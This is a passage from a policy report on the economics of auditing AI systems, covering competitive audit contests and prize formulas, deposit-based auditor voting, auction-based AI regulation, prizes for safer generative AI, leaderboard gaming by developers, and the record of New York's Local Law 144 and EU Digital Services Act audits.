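Biswas and colleagues' defence divides the audit into rounds and caps how much each auditor can contribute per round. Auditors then give less weight to any auditor whose new figures don't fit its earlier ones. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same sample, so its results stay fairly steady, while a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its figures to cancel out everyone else's. With this defence, very unfair and moderately unfair models never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Verdicts on nearly fair models remained easier to flip. The defence assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate and that the model's owner can't recognise the auditors' queries. A developer that hosts a copy of its tool specially for an audit would violate the second assumption.

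### How hard do auditors work in a contest?

The detection figures above hold each auditor's effort fixed, but a contest changes it. Economists often use a model named after Gordon Tullock, in which each entrant's chance of winning a prize equals its share of the total effort. An auditor that spends x when all the auditors together spend X expects to earn

V × x/X − x

where V is the prize. If n equally able auditors each choose the best x given what the others do, each spends V(n − 1)/n². With a prize of 50,000:

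| Auditors | Each spends | Together they spend | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12,500 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 4,500 | 45,000 | 500 |

As more auditors enter, total effort rises but each auditor does less work. This helps to find flaws that many people might stumble on, such as a low rank for one unusual job title, but works poorly for flaws that take one auditor a lot of work to find. If tracing a bias back to the training data takes 10,000 worth of work by one auditor, each of two entrants would do enough to find it, but none of five would.

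Entry costs also limit the number of auditors. If every auditor must spend 1,000 to learn how the tool works, the seventh entrant still expects a small profit, but the eighth expects a loss.

A strong favourite discourages every auditor, including itself. Suppose there are two auditors, and one needs three times as much money as the other to do the same work. The weaker one has little hope of winning, so it does less, and the stronger one can then do less too. Together they do half as much useful work as two equally efficient auditors. AI may create such favourites. *Shuttle* (Xue, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI scanner that its own builders entered in a public contest against other code auditors. The contest drew 896 researchers and ended in November 2026. The scanner finished third overall. It reported 34 of the 72 flaws that counted, including six of the eight most severe, which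 left more than half for others to find. If hundreds of entrants had run that same scanner, they would mostly have reported the same 34.

### One prize or many?

A single prize for the best audit wastes information. The auditor that comes fifth might be the only one to notice that the tool marks down disabled applicants, yet it would earn nothing for finding this. Splitting the prize into a share for each flaw avoids this problem, provided the size of each share depends on how many auditors report that flaw.

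Code4rena's *Awarding* sets out a working formula. For a severe flaw that n entrants report, each receives 10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹/n points, and the points determine each entrant's share of a fixed pool:

| Entrants who report the flaw | Points for each | Points in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 5.2 |

Suppose an auditor has time to pursue one of two leads. The first is an obvious flaw that four others will also report. The auditor has a 60% chance of confirming it, which makes the lead worth 0.63 points on average. The second is an obscure flaw that nobody else will find. The chance of confirming it is only 20%, but the lead is worth 2 points on average. The formula therefore encourages auditors to examine different parts of the system. Code4rena also reserves a tenth of the pool for whoever finds the most unique flaws, and gives the best report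 of each flaw 30% more. AgentArena's *Reward Distribution*, the rulebook of a platform where AI agents compete to audit code, penalises duplicates more gently, subtracting one point from a starting weight of 16 for each duplicate.

Unlike payment per failure, however, a fixed pool saves the developer nothing if it repairs flaws beforehand.

Even with such rules, extra entrants soon add little. Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024) examined about three years of Code4rena's results and calculated, for each contest, the smallest group of entrants who together found every credited flaw. The number of successful entrants almost doubled over the period, but the size of that group stayed the same. Removing the most skilled auditors hurt the results most, though the remaining crowd still had some value. Consensys Diligence sells conventional audits,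 so it gains if readers conclude that contests are wasteful. A sponsor also can't hire the smallest group in advance, because it can be identified only after the contest.

Sponsors also pay for checking the reports that auditors submit. *SPECA* (2026) describes a four-week contest on the software behind the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, with a pool of $2 million. Entrants submitted 366 reports, which yielded 101 valid issues, so judges had to read between three and four reports, on average, for each valid issue.

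On a limited budget, spreading auditors across systems may be better than assigning several to the same one. If each auditor has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, the first audit adds 30 percentage points to the chance of finding it, the second 21 and the fifth only 7. A fund that can afford 40 audits could examine 40 CV-ranking tools once or eight of them five times. If every tool has one such flaw, auditors would find 12 on average under the first plan and fewer than 7 under the second. Repeated audits make sense mainly for systems where one missed flaw would do exceptional harm, such as a ranking tool that dominates its market.

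### Paying the better of two reviewers

A prize can also go to whichever auditor does the more careful work. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, used this idea to check exam questions for AI models. Two experts reviewed each question without knowing who the other was. Both received a basic wage, and the higher-scoring reviewer also received a bonus if their score cleared a minimum. Without the minimum, one reviewer could win the bonus even if both did almost nothing. The organisers re-examined a random 5 to 10% of approved questions and penalised both reviewers of any question in which they found a flaw.

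The bonus must exceed the extra cost of careful work divided by how much that work raises the chance of winning. If careful work costs an extra 20 and raises the chance by at least 25 percentage points, a bonus above 80 is enough.

The share of questions that reviewers rejected or sent back rose from 41% under flat pay to 58% under the new scheme. Jin and colleagues call this the caught-flaw rate, but it would also rise if reviewers became needlessly strict or the questions got worse. The drop in the share of approved questions that later failed an audit, from 8.7% to 3.4%, is better evidence that reviewing improved. The researchers did not assign the payment schemes at random. The flat-pay phase came first, and the bonus and the audits began together, so we can't tell how much each contributed or whether the reviewers had changed.

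Using this scheme for a CV-ranking tool requires someone who can score the two audits. An organiser could plant a known bias in a copy of the tool, as Anthropic did with its model, and see which auditor finds it. But a planted bias may be easier or harder to find than a real one, so auditors could become good at finding planted biases rather than real ones.

### Deposits and the lone dissenter

Shen and colleagues propose a scheme for AI add-ons that punishes bad verdicts more directly. At least five auditors put down a deposit, examine the add-on separately and vote. Each vote is weighted by the auditor's record, and the add-on passes if "safe" votes carry at least 60% of the weight. Auditors who vote with the consensus earn a reward, and those who vote against it lose twice the base reward from their deposits. If a later re-audit reverses an approval, the auditors who approved the add-on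 also lose twice the base reward. The person who raised the alarm receives 30% of the forfeited money, and the auditors who had voted against approval share 40%.

This can punish the auditor that competitive auditing is supposed to reward. Suppose the base reward is 10, and one of five auditors with perfect records finds a subtle bias that the other four missed. If it votes "unsafe", it loses 20 at once and recovers 32 only if a re-audit later proves it right. If it votes "safe" with the others, it earns 10, then loses 20 if a re-audit reverses the approval. Leaving reputation aside, dissent pays better than approval only if the chance of a reversal is above about 58%. If two auditors dissent, each recovers only 12. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that honest dissenters may not get all their money back, and give them a boost in reputation as well.

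The scheme assumes that honest auditors hold most of the voting weight. Shen and colleagues show that, under this assumption, honest voting is the best choice even for an auditor that has received a bribe smaller than the deposit it would lose. But if a developer bribes a majority, the bribed auditors become the consensus and collect the rewards, while the honest ones lose their deposits. The researchers tested collusion only in simulations, with 20 to 40% of auditors colluding.

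Even when all the auditors are honest, the majority can be wrong. If five auditors each have a 30% chance of seeing a flaw, they will approve the flawed system most of the time. Deposits therefore suit questions on which careful auditors nearly always agree, such as whether a program sends passwords to a stranger. In bias audits, it would be safer for auditors to lose their deposits only when a validator has repeated the test and shown their verdict to be wrong.

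*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that many independent "validators" write secret tests for AI models and review each other's tests. Each validator would publish a digital fingerprint of its test in advance, so that it couldn't alter the test after seeing the results. After use, the tests would become public, and other validators would judge their quality. Careless or dishonest validators would lose reputation and face financial penalties. The existing prototype is meant for comparing models' abilities rather than certifying products. Rival auditors of a hiring tool could each write secret CVs, so that the developer couldn't prepare for any one set.

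### Two signatures on one verdict

Financial auditing has an older version of the idea. France requires companies that publish consolidated accounts to appoint two auditors, who divide the work, review each other's part and sign one opinion. In a dual audit, by contrast, each auditor would examine everything separately.

Shared responsibility can make both auditors careless. In the earlier example of strict liability, a certifier that spent 30 on care cut its chance of passing a harmful tool from 20% to 5%. The tool would do 1,000 of harm, so care saved the certifier 150 in expected damages. If two auditors instead each examine the whole tool, and split the damages when both pass it, each has less reason to take care. If the other auditor is careless, care lowers the chance that both pass the harmful tool from 4% to 1%, which saves an auditor only 15. If the other is careful, it saves less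 than 4. Both savings are below the cost of 30, so neither auditor takes care. Together they pass the harmful tool 4% of the time, compared with 5% for one careful auditor, and this small gain disappears if they make the same mistakes.

When several auditors examine the same system, each should be judged on its own report, sealed before it sees the others'. However, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that cover whole AI systems, found that more than two-thirds spread joint responsibility across several parties. It argues that this weakens their legitimacy as audits, despite the benefit of more perspectives. If one firm tests a system's ranking model and another reviews its data, an applicant with a complaint can't easily tell which firm should have caught the problem.

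### Fake identities and collusion

When several auditors can be rewarded, one auditor may pose as several to earn more. Code4rena designed its formula partly to prevent this, and it works if nobody else has found the flaw, because reporting it twice earns 8.5 points and reporting it once earns 10. But Drastic Watermelon (2025) points out in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* that duplicate reports can earn more once someone else has reported the flaw. With one rival, an auditor earns 4.25 points by reporting it once and 4.82 by reporting it from two accounts. The second account also reduces the rival's share from 4.25 to 2.41.

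An auditor who submits the same finding under two identities takes a risk if they can't see the other reports. If at most one rival could report that finding, cheating raises the auditor's payout on average only when the chance of the rival doing so is above about 73%. Some contests remove this risk by telling entrants about duplicates while submissions are still open. Organisers can withhold this information until submissions close and check entrants' identity documents.

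Prizes for rank are easier to exploit, because one person can win both first and second place. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, applied the published prizes of one programming contest to the results on one of its tracks. They calculated that a winner with two accounts would have taken $9,600 instead of $6,000. They show that in contests to improve a program's score, extra accounts bring no gain if each entry is paid only for the progress it adds and scores are exact. In an audit, paying only the first person to report each flaw has a similar effect. But it also encourages hasty reports, and a cheat can still divide one flaw into several. To catch this, a judge would have to recognise that low ranks for "parental leave" and for "career break" have the same cause.

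Fake identities are a smaller problem in a regulated market, where an authority approves every auditor and knows who owns it. Collusion between real firms is harder to prevent. Auditors who meet on every contract can agree to do little and take turns winning the bonus. Jin and colleagues admit that their theory doesn't rule this out, and they rely on random audits to deter it. Changing the pairs at random would also help, as long as there are enough qualified firms. If only three can examine recruitment software, the same firms will soon be paired again, which makes collusion easier.

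### Letting many parties in

Each additional auditor adds to the risk that the developer's secrets or the applicants' data will leak. If each auditor has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of five will leak is nearly 10%. Shen and colleagues require each auditor to post a separate bond, which it forfeits if it is proven to have leaked. They concede that a bond can't stop an auditor from passing on what it has seen, and that it is hard to prove which of several auditors was responsible for a leak.

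Restricting what the auditors see would lower the risk, but it might also lower their chance of finding anything, if Anthropic's team without training data is a guide. For a CV-ranking tool, a reasonable compromise might be to let all five auditors query a hosted copy with invented CVs, but let only two inspect the training data, on the developer's premises. If any auditor found a suspicious pattern, those two could look for its cause.

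## Can developers be made to compete on safety?

A sponsor can also make developers compete by rewarding whoever builds the safer system. Employers could do this by preferring hiring tools with better certificates, but they have little reason to pay to prevent harm that falls on job applicants. Two recent proposals have a public body supply the reward instead, one through an auction for AI systems that need approval and the other through a series of prizes for safer generative AI.

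### An auction in which safety spending is the bid

Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe an auction with four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety score, a reward for doing better and a deadline.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its system comply. This spending is its bid, and the developer can't recover it.
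3. The regulator tests the systems and bars any that score below the minimum from sale.
4. It pairs the remaining systems at random. Both systems in a pair may go on sale, but only the developer of the safer one gets the reward, which might be a tax credit.

Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers have spent their money too. None of it goes to the regulator.

With a minimum but no reward, a developer does best to spend exactly what the minimum costs, or to stay out if its sales are worth less than that. With the reward, a developer that spends only the minimum loses to any rival that spends slightly more. If every developer allows for this, the best bid is

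b = c + v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

where c is the cost of reaching the minimum, v is what the reward is worth to this developer, and F(z) is the share of rivals to whom it is worth less than z. Developers that value the reward more also spend more, so F(v) is the chance of winning. The reward is therefore worth v × F(v) on average. The developer keeps the integral as profit and spends the rest on safety beyond the minimum. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer can gain by changing its own bid alone.

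In the paper's simplest case, the total value of selling a system and winning the reward varies evenly between developers from 0 to 1, and the reward makes up anything from none to half of it. Let 1 stand for €1 million, and let the minimum cost €500,000. For one maker of a CV-ranking tool, sales are worth €450,000 and the reward €200,000:

| | Minimum only | Minimum and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compliance | €500,000 | €555,500 |
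| Chance of the reward | none | 55% |
| Average value of the reward | €0 | €111,000 |
| Expected profit | −€50,000, so it stays out | €5,500, so it takes part |

A developer that takes part gains €94,500 if its tool wins the comparison and loses €105,500 if it doesn't. The model assumes that developers care only about their average payoff, but a small firm might not risk the loss.

Random pairing can also be unfair, because the developer of the second-safest system earns nothing if it is paired with the developer of the safest. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times and paying each developer in proportion to its wins, or paying by rank, so that the developer in the middle receives half the reward.

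### What the simulated gains mean

The paper reports that the auction raises spending on compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15%, compared with a plain minimum. These figures come from the paper's model, under two assumptions about how developers' values vary, and not from data on real developers. They also depend on how much the minimum costs. In the model's simplest case, average spending is about 19% above a minimum that costs €250,000, but only 12% above one that costs €500,000. The gain in participation disappears when the minimum is very cheap or very expensive, because nearly all developers, or nearly none, then take part with or without a reward.

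The figures are also approximate because the formula counts as a rival every developer whose sales and reward are together worth more than the minimum costs. Some of those developers would lose money by taking part, so they would stay out, and the actual set of rivals would be different.

Spending 20% more doesn't make a system 20% safer. Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to recognise gender from faces and measured how far their error rates differed between racial groups. Raising the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50% cut the average gap from 22.6 to 9.4. But raising it from 25% to 30%, a 20% increase in minority data, only cut the gap from 15.8 to 15.4. Higher participation means that more tools reach the market, all of them above the minimum, but it doesn't make any single tool safer.

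The reward can cost more than the safety spending it produces. If the developer in the table would have sold its tool anyway, a sponsor paying cash gives it €111,000 on average and gets €55,500 of extra safety spending. That could still be worthwhile if each euro spent on safety prevents several euros of harm, but nobody has estimated how much harm such spending prevents for CV-ranking tools.

### Prizes for safer generative AI

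The ZEW economists who proposed the market for red teaming also want the EU to pay for breakthroughs in generative AI safety. In *Safe AI Made in the EU*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) argue that developers invest too little in safety because they bear only a fraction of the cost when their models cause harm. They also think that filters and extra training can't fully repair the current technology, which has no built-in guarantee of factual accuracy, for example. They add that the EU's existing AI programmes mostly fund computing power, data and adoption.

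The proposed Safe Generative AI Innovation Program would set a series of milestones, each with a fixed prize. The first developer whose model reaches a milestone wins its prize, and the others can compete for the next one. The EU would not prescribe a method and would pay nothing until somebody succeeded.

Each milestone needs to measure both safety and general performance, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. A milestone might require that no more than 1% of a model's factual statements are false and that it still answers 95% of reasonable questions. The ZEW economists would measure safety through red teaming by independent testers and validators. For general performance, they suggest public comparisons such as Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

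Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a different cause of underinvestment, which matters for deciding who should get the money. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, which lose money when the model misbehaves. The supplier can charge more for a safer model, but bargaining leaves it with only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little. The firms then add their own safety training. If a firm wants a total safety level of 100 and the supplier provides 60, the firm adds 40. If a prize leads the supplier to provide 80, the firm adds only 20 and the total is still 100.

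Tsoy finds that in that situation a subsidy raises safety only if it goes to the firms. Paying the supplier works when the firms add nothing themselves. A prize for language models might therefore do little for the safety of a CV-ranking tool whose developer already does its own safety training, although it would save that developer money. Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, so we can't use it to judge whether prizes would produce the breakthroughs ZEW has in mind.

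### How good is the comparison with vaccines?

The ZEW economists cite a scheme for pneumococcal vaccines as evidence that paying for results works. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment, a promise to help pay for a product once it exists. Under the terms described in *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), manufacturers agreed to supply low-income countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. A firm that promised 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million, which it received as a top-up on the first doses sold.

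Three vaccines qualified, and vaccinations under the scheme had saved an estimated 700,000 lives by 2020. Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the scheme, say that nobody knows what would have happened without it. In the best available comparison, coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment.

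The AI programme differs from this in several ways:

| | Vaccine commitment | Proposed AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the money | Doses that countries buy | Reaching a milestone first |
| State of the technology | One vaccine on sale, others in late trials | Breakthroughs still needed |
| Evidence of quality | Clinical trials | Safety tests that researchers are still developing |
| Evidence of demand | Countries pay part of the price | None |

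The vaccine scheme mainly encouraged firms to build factories for products that were nearly ready, so it is weak evidence that a prize can bring about an invention. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds that the best design depends heavily on a product's stage of development. For products that are far from ready, the 2020 paper recommends making buyers pay a share, so that donors don't reward a product that meets the specification but that nobody wants. The AI programme could copy this by paying part of each prize only as hospitals or employers adopt the model.

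The ZEW economists also mention the Grand Challenge, a contest for self-driving vehicles run by the American defence research agency DARPA. It is a closer parallel because it too rewarded a technical achievement before there was a market. But a safety contest would first need a definition of "safe", whereas anyone can see whether a car has finished a course.

### Can developers game the score?

Both designs make a score worth money, which gives developers a reason to raise the score even if the system becomes no safer. The ZEW economists give the example of a test that looks for forbidden words. Developers could train their models to avoid those words, but the models could still produce harmful text. The economists expect red teaming to resist this because different testers try different things, and they describe Chatbot Arena as difficult to game.

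Chatbot Arena turned out to be easier to game than expected. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed two million of its comparisons and found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before one release. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about 10 points too high on average. In an experiment, training on the site's data also raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the site. Whatever the researchers' motives, the organisers could adopt their main remedies, which are to publish every score and to limit how many versions a developer may test at once, for instance to three. Choosing the best of three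 would still add about 4 points, so a contest with money at stake should accept only one.

The auction paper leaves the testing procedure to future work. It assumes that developers and the regulator evaluate systems on the same kind of data, which is doubtful for hiring. A developer might test its tool on applications for office jobs, while the regulator tests it on applications for nursing jobs. Measures of fairness and other aspects of safety are not yet standardised, according to *UMD Research Sends AI Safety to Market*, an article from the researchers' own university, the University of Maryland.

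Developers could also collude. If two rivals agree to spend only the minimum, each saves the extra money and still has an even chance of the reward. Collusion is easier when there are few competitors, as there may be for some biometric systems.

### One scale for a CV-ranking tool and a biometric system?

Bornstein and colleagues say that a regulator can combine several measures into one score by weighting them. This is easy to calculate, but the weights can decide which system wins. Suppose a CV-ranking tool scores 90 for equal treatment and 60 for security, while a face-recognition system scores 70 and 85. With equal weights, the face-recognition system wins by 77.5 to 75. If equal treatment counts for 60% of the score, the CV-ranking tool wins by 78 to 76.

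Using a single measure for both face recognition and the CV-ranking tool doesn't solve the problem. The paper's face experiment compares groups' error rates, which requires knowing the right answer in each case. Testers know whose face is in each picture, but they rarely know which rejected applicants would have done the job well. Even with perfect data, a 1% error rate would mean missed interviews for the CV-ranking tool and possibly wrongful police stops for face recognition. Putting a price on each harm would give a common scale in principle, but the prices would be political judgements.

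A CV-ranking tool and a biometric system therefore shouldn't compete on one scale. Separate contests are more workable, and the auction allows them because it requires only a ranking of similar systems. Bornstein and colleagues note that even rough grades, such as a high, medium or low pass, are enough. A regulator could run every CV-ranking tool on the same secret CVs and reward the better half. It would probably also have to divide the tools by language and type of job, which would leave fewer rivals to compare in each group.

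### How large must the reward be?

In the auction's simplest case, the reward is worth a third as much as the sales on average, which is very generous. The paper's illustrations are a $10,000 tax credit and a Google model whose release is worth $3 billion, and no developer of that size would change its plans for such a credit. If the reward were worth a tenth as much to every developer, the extra spending in the earlier example would fall to a tenth, from €55,500 to €5,550, or about 1% of the cost of the minimum.

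A prize that only the first developer wins has to be larger still. If reaching a milestone costs €10 million and four developers are equally likely to reach it first, each will try only if the prize exceeds €40 million, unless it also benefits from the work in other ways. The ZEW economists would rather the prize be too large than too small. Kremer and colleagues reach the same view about vaccine prices, because people die if a low price drives manufacturers away.

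To find the right amount, the ZEW economists would ask a random sample of registered developers what is the smallest prize they would compete for and how much they would pay for a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI. The organisers would then sell each developer processors at the price named by another developer that asked for a similar prize. A developer that exaggerates the prize it needs would probably be charged the price named by a rival with more expensive plans, and so overpay.

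The penalty for exaggerating has to exceed the expected gain. Overpaying by €10,000 on each of five processors costs a developer €50,000. If the exaggeration raises the prize by €1 million and the developer has a 10% chance of winning, it gains €100,000 on average. The organisers would have to sell it more than ten processors to make exaggerating unprofitable. The ZEW economists acknowledge that developers might also collude or misunderstand the procedure.

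### What happens to the losers?

Applicants don't choose which tool ranks them, so many will depend on a developer that lost the contest or never tried to win. In the auction, a developer that values the reward at only €50,000 spends about €3,500 more on safety than the legal minimum. Without an enforced minimum, it would spend almost nothing, so the reward can't replace the legal requirement.

Contests may even make developers that are losing behave less safely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe way of developing AI, even in the version with the highest risk to themselves. The experiment rewarded speed, not safety, so it doesn't test either proposal. But ZEW's programme also pays whoever reaches a milestone first, and a developer that has fallen behind might neglect risks that the milestone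 doesn't measure.

The minimum must also be strict enough. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below the level firms would choose anyway changes nothing, while one that is too strict makes firms give up the technology. ZEW's programme has no minimum of its own, so a developer that misses every milestone can still sell its model, subject only to existing law.

### What EU law would have to add

The AI Act doesn't provide a minimum that the auction could use, because developers set their own thresholds. Harmonised standards might narrow that choice, but Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported in summer 2026 that work on them was continuing. To run the auction for CV-ranking tools, the EU would have to add:

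- a public minimum score for this use, in place of each developer's own threshold;
- a duty to submit the tool for outside testing before sale;
- a single body that runs the same secret test on every tool, accepts one version from each developer and publishes all the scores;
- a reward, and a budget to pay for it.

The Commission can move recruitment systems from internal control to outside assessment without a new law, but this would supply only the second item. Several notified bodies using different tests would issue certificates but not comparable scores.

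Choosing a reward is also difficult. Bornstein and colleagues suggest faster approval, as American regulators offer for important drugs. This is worthless to the maker of a CV-ranking tool, who assesses it under internal control and doesn't have to wait for approval. It could be valuable to the developer of a face-recognition system waiting for one of the first notified bodies, but moving one developer forward delays the others. Tax credits would have to come from national governments, because the EU doesn't levy corporate income tax.

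ZEW's programme would need less new law because it is a funding scheme, which the EU could run without amending the AI Act. The ZEW economists point out that milestone contracts are already common in public purchasing, and suggest the European Innovation Council or the Joint European Disruptive Initiative as possible hosts. The EU would still have to find the money, appoint a board of experts and define the milestones.

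The same approach could work on a smaller scale for hiring. The EU could offer a prize for the first CV-ranking method that keeps differences between groups below a set limit on secret paired CVs, without becoming less accurate. The ZEW economists suggest that the rules could require winners to publish their models. The losers could then copy the winning hiring method, and the regulator could raise the minimum for everyone. Developers that already sell CV-ranking tools might hesitate to enter, because winning would make their future obligations stricter. The best entries might therefore come from universities and newcomers.

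## What happened where AI and platform audits were already required or sold?

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain software to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to hire auditors every year, and some AI developers buy audits voluntarily. None of these cases had a comparison group like the one in Gujarat, so they are better evidence of how auditors behave than of whether audits reduce harm.

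### What New York's auditors measure

Under the regulations that accompany the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the auditor compares candidates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a CV-ranking tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

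If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can hide large differences among the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the top half contains 520 men and 480 women. The impact ratio is 0.92, where 1 means equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and they are 80 men and 20 women, a woman is a quarter as likely as a man to get an interview.

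The audit doesn't cover age or disability, so a tool that ranks older applicants too low could get a perfect result. The first American settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned age, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), the main study of how employers responded to the law.

Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. American regulators treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate possible discrimination, but the city only requires employers to publish the ratio. Legislators hoped that applicants would avoid employers with bad results, and that employers would then choose fairer tools. But an applicant who dislikes the result may have no other option, because the employer need not offer a human review unless another law requires one.

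### How employers stay out of scope

The employer hires and pays the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result. The city put the duty on employers because it has no power over developers based elsewhere. But most employers rent their tools, so they and their auditors usually can't see the training data or the tools' inner workings. Some employers rely on an audit supplied by the developer. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warns them not to assume that such an audit meets the legal requirements.

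Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers rent the same CV-ranking tool. If one gives the rank 60% of the weight in its decision and the interview 40%, while the other gives each 50%, only the first needs an audit. Outsiders can't see what weights an employer uses.

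For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3%). We can't conclude that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have sent notices by email or posted their audits where the students didn't find them. "Null compliance" is the study's term for this uncertainty.

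This uncertainty also prevents the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described. An employer that stays silent may have no covered tool, so applicants can't infer anything from its silence.

Publishing can also be expensive because a bad ratio is useful evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Fines under Local Law 144 reach at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and publishing it adds $50,000 in expected legal costs. Even at the maximum fine, an employer saves money by skipping both unless the chance of being fined is above about 13%. When *Null Compliance* appeared, its researchers knew of no complaints to the city.

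Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with worse results could have decided that their tools were out of scope, or kept the audits to themselves. So we can't infer much about hiring tools in general from the published audits. Some employers avoided the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

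Under the AI Act, authorities can at least use a register to check the systems that developers have declared exempt. New York City has no such register and no central collection of audits.

### When the state checked the city's work

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

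This was in effect a back-check on the regulator. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The 32 companies had all published something, so the review provides no evidence about employers that published nothing.

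The department relied mainly on complaints, although applicants rarely know whether a tool has ranked them. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's public hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department also did not consult the technical experts available to it in another city office when judging possible violations.

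The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better complaint handling and more use of technical experts. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt say the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative, while *Null Compliance* says the law grants no such investigatory powers.

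New York has therefore created a small market for audits but little pressure to make them good. An employer that buys a careless audit faces almost no risk unless the department reads it carefully.

### Who audits the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is clearer about who needs an audit. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must then arrange and pay for a yearly audit. The auditor checks whether the service complies with the law's entire chapter on platforms' duties, from handling complaints to limiting "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content.

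Platforms published the first round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). EY's clients included Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The other two audits were of X, which hired the consultancy FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia, which hired the AI specialist Holistic AI.

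The concentration is partly a result of the law's own requirements. An auditor must understand risk management, algorithms and the harms that platforms can cause to society, and few firms can show all three. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, lists the main rules on independence:

- The auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services in the previous 12 months.
- Its fee must not depend on the result.
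- It may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

The ten-year limit can't force any auditor out until the 2030s. The 12-month rule still lets a firm move from consulting to auditing after a break. Zornetta notes that many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms they audited.

Before the first reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional auditors' standard methods might crowd out more ambitious ways of testing algorithms. The first two rounds largely bear this out.

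### Many negative verdicts, mostly on routine duties

If clients' money made auditors lenient, we might expect most platforms to pass. Instead, most of them failed, as KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows:

| | Reports published in 2024 | Reports published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall verdict | 16 | 19 |
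| Obligations judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations judged negative | 11% | 6% |

*From regulation to reality*, an earlier article in KPMG's magazine Compact, counts 18 negative verdicts in 2024 rather than 16. The two sources may have counted reports without an overall verdict differently. In 2025, only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive verdict. Temu and XNXX should have published their first audits that year but had not done so by December.

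The two sets of figures look so different because a platform can meet nearly all of its obligations and still fail overall. Failures were most common where a breach is easy to prove. In 2025, 43% of reports were negative on the duty to tell people promptly what was decided about content they had reported and how to appeal. None was negative on the rules about recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see.

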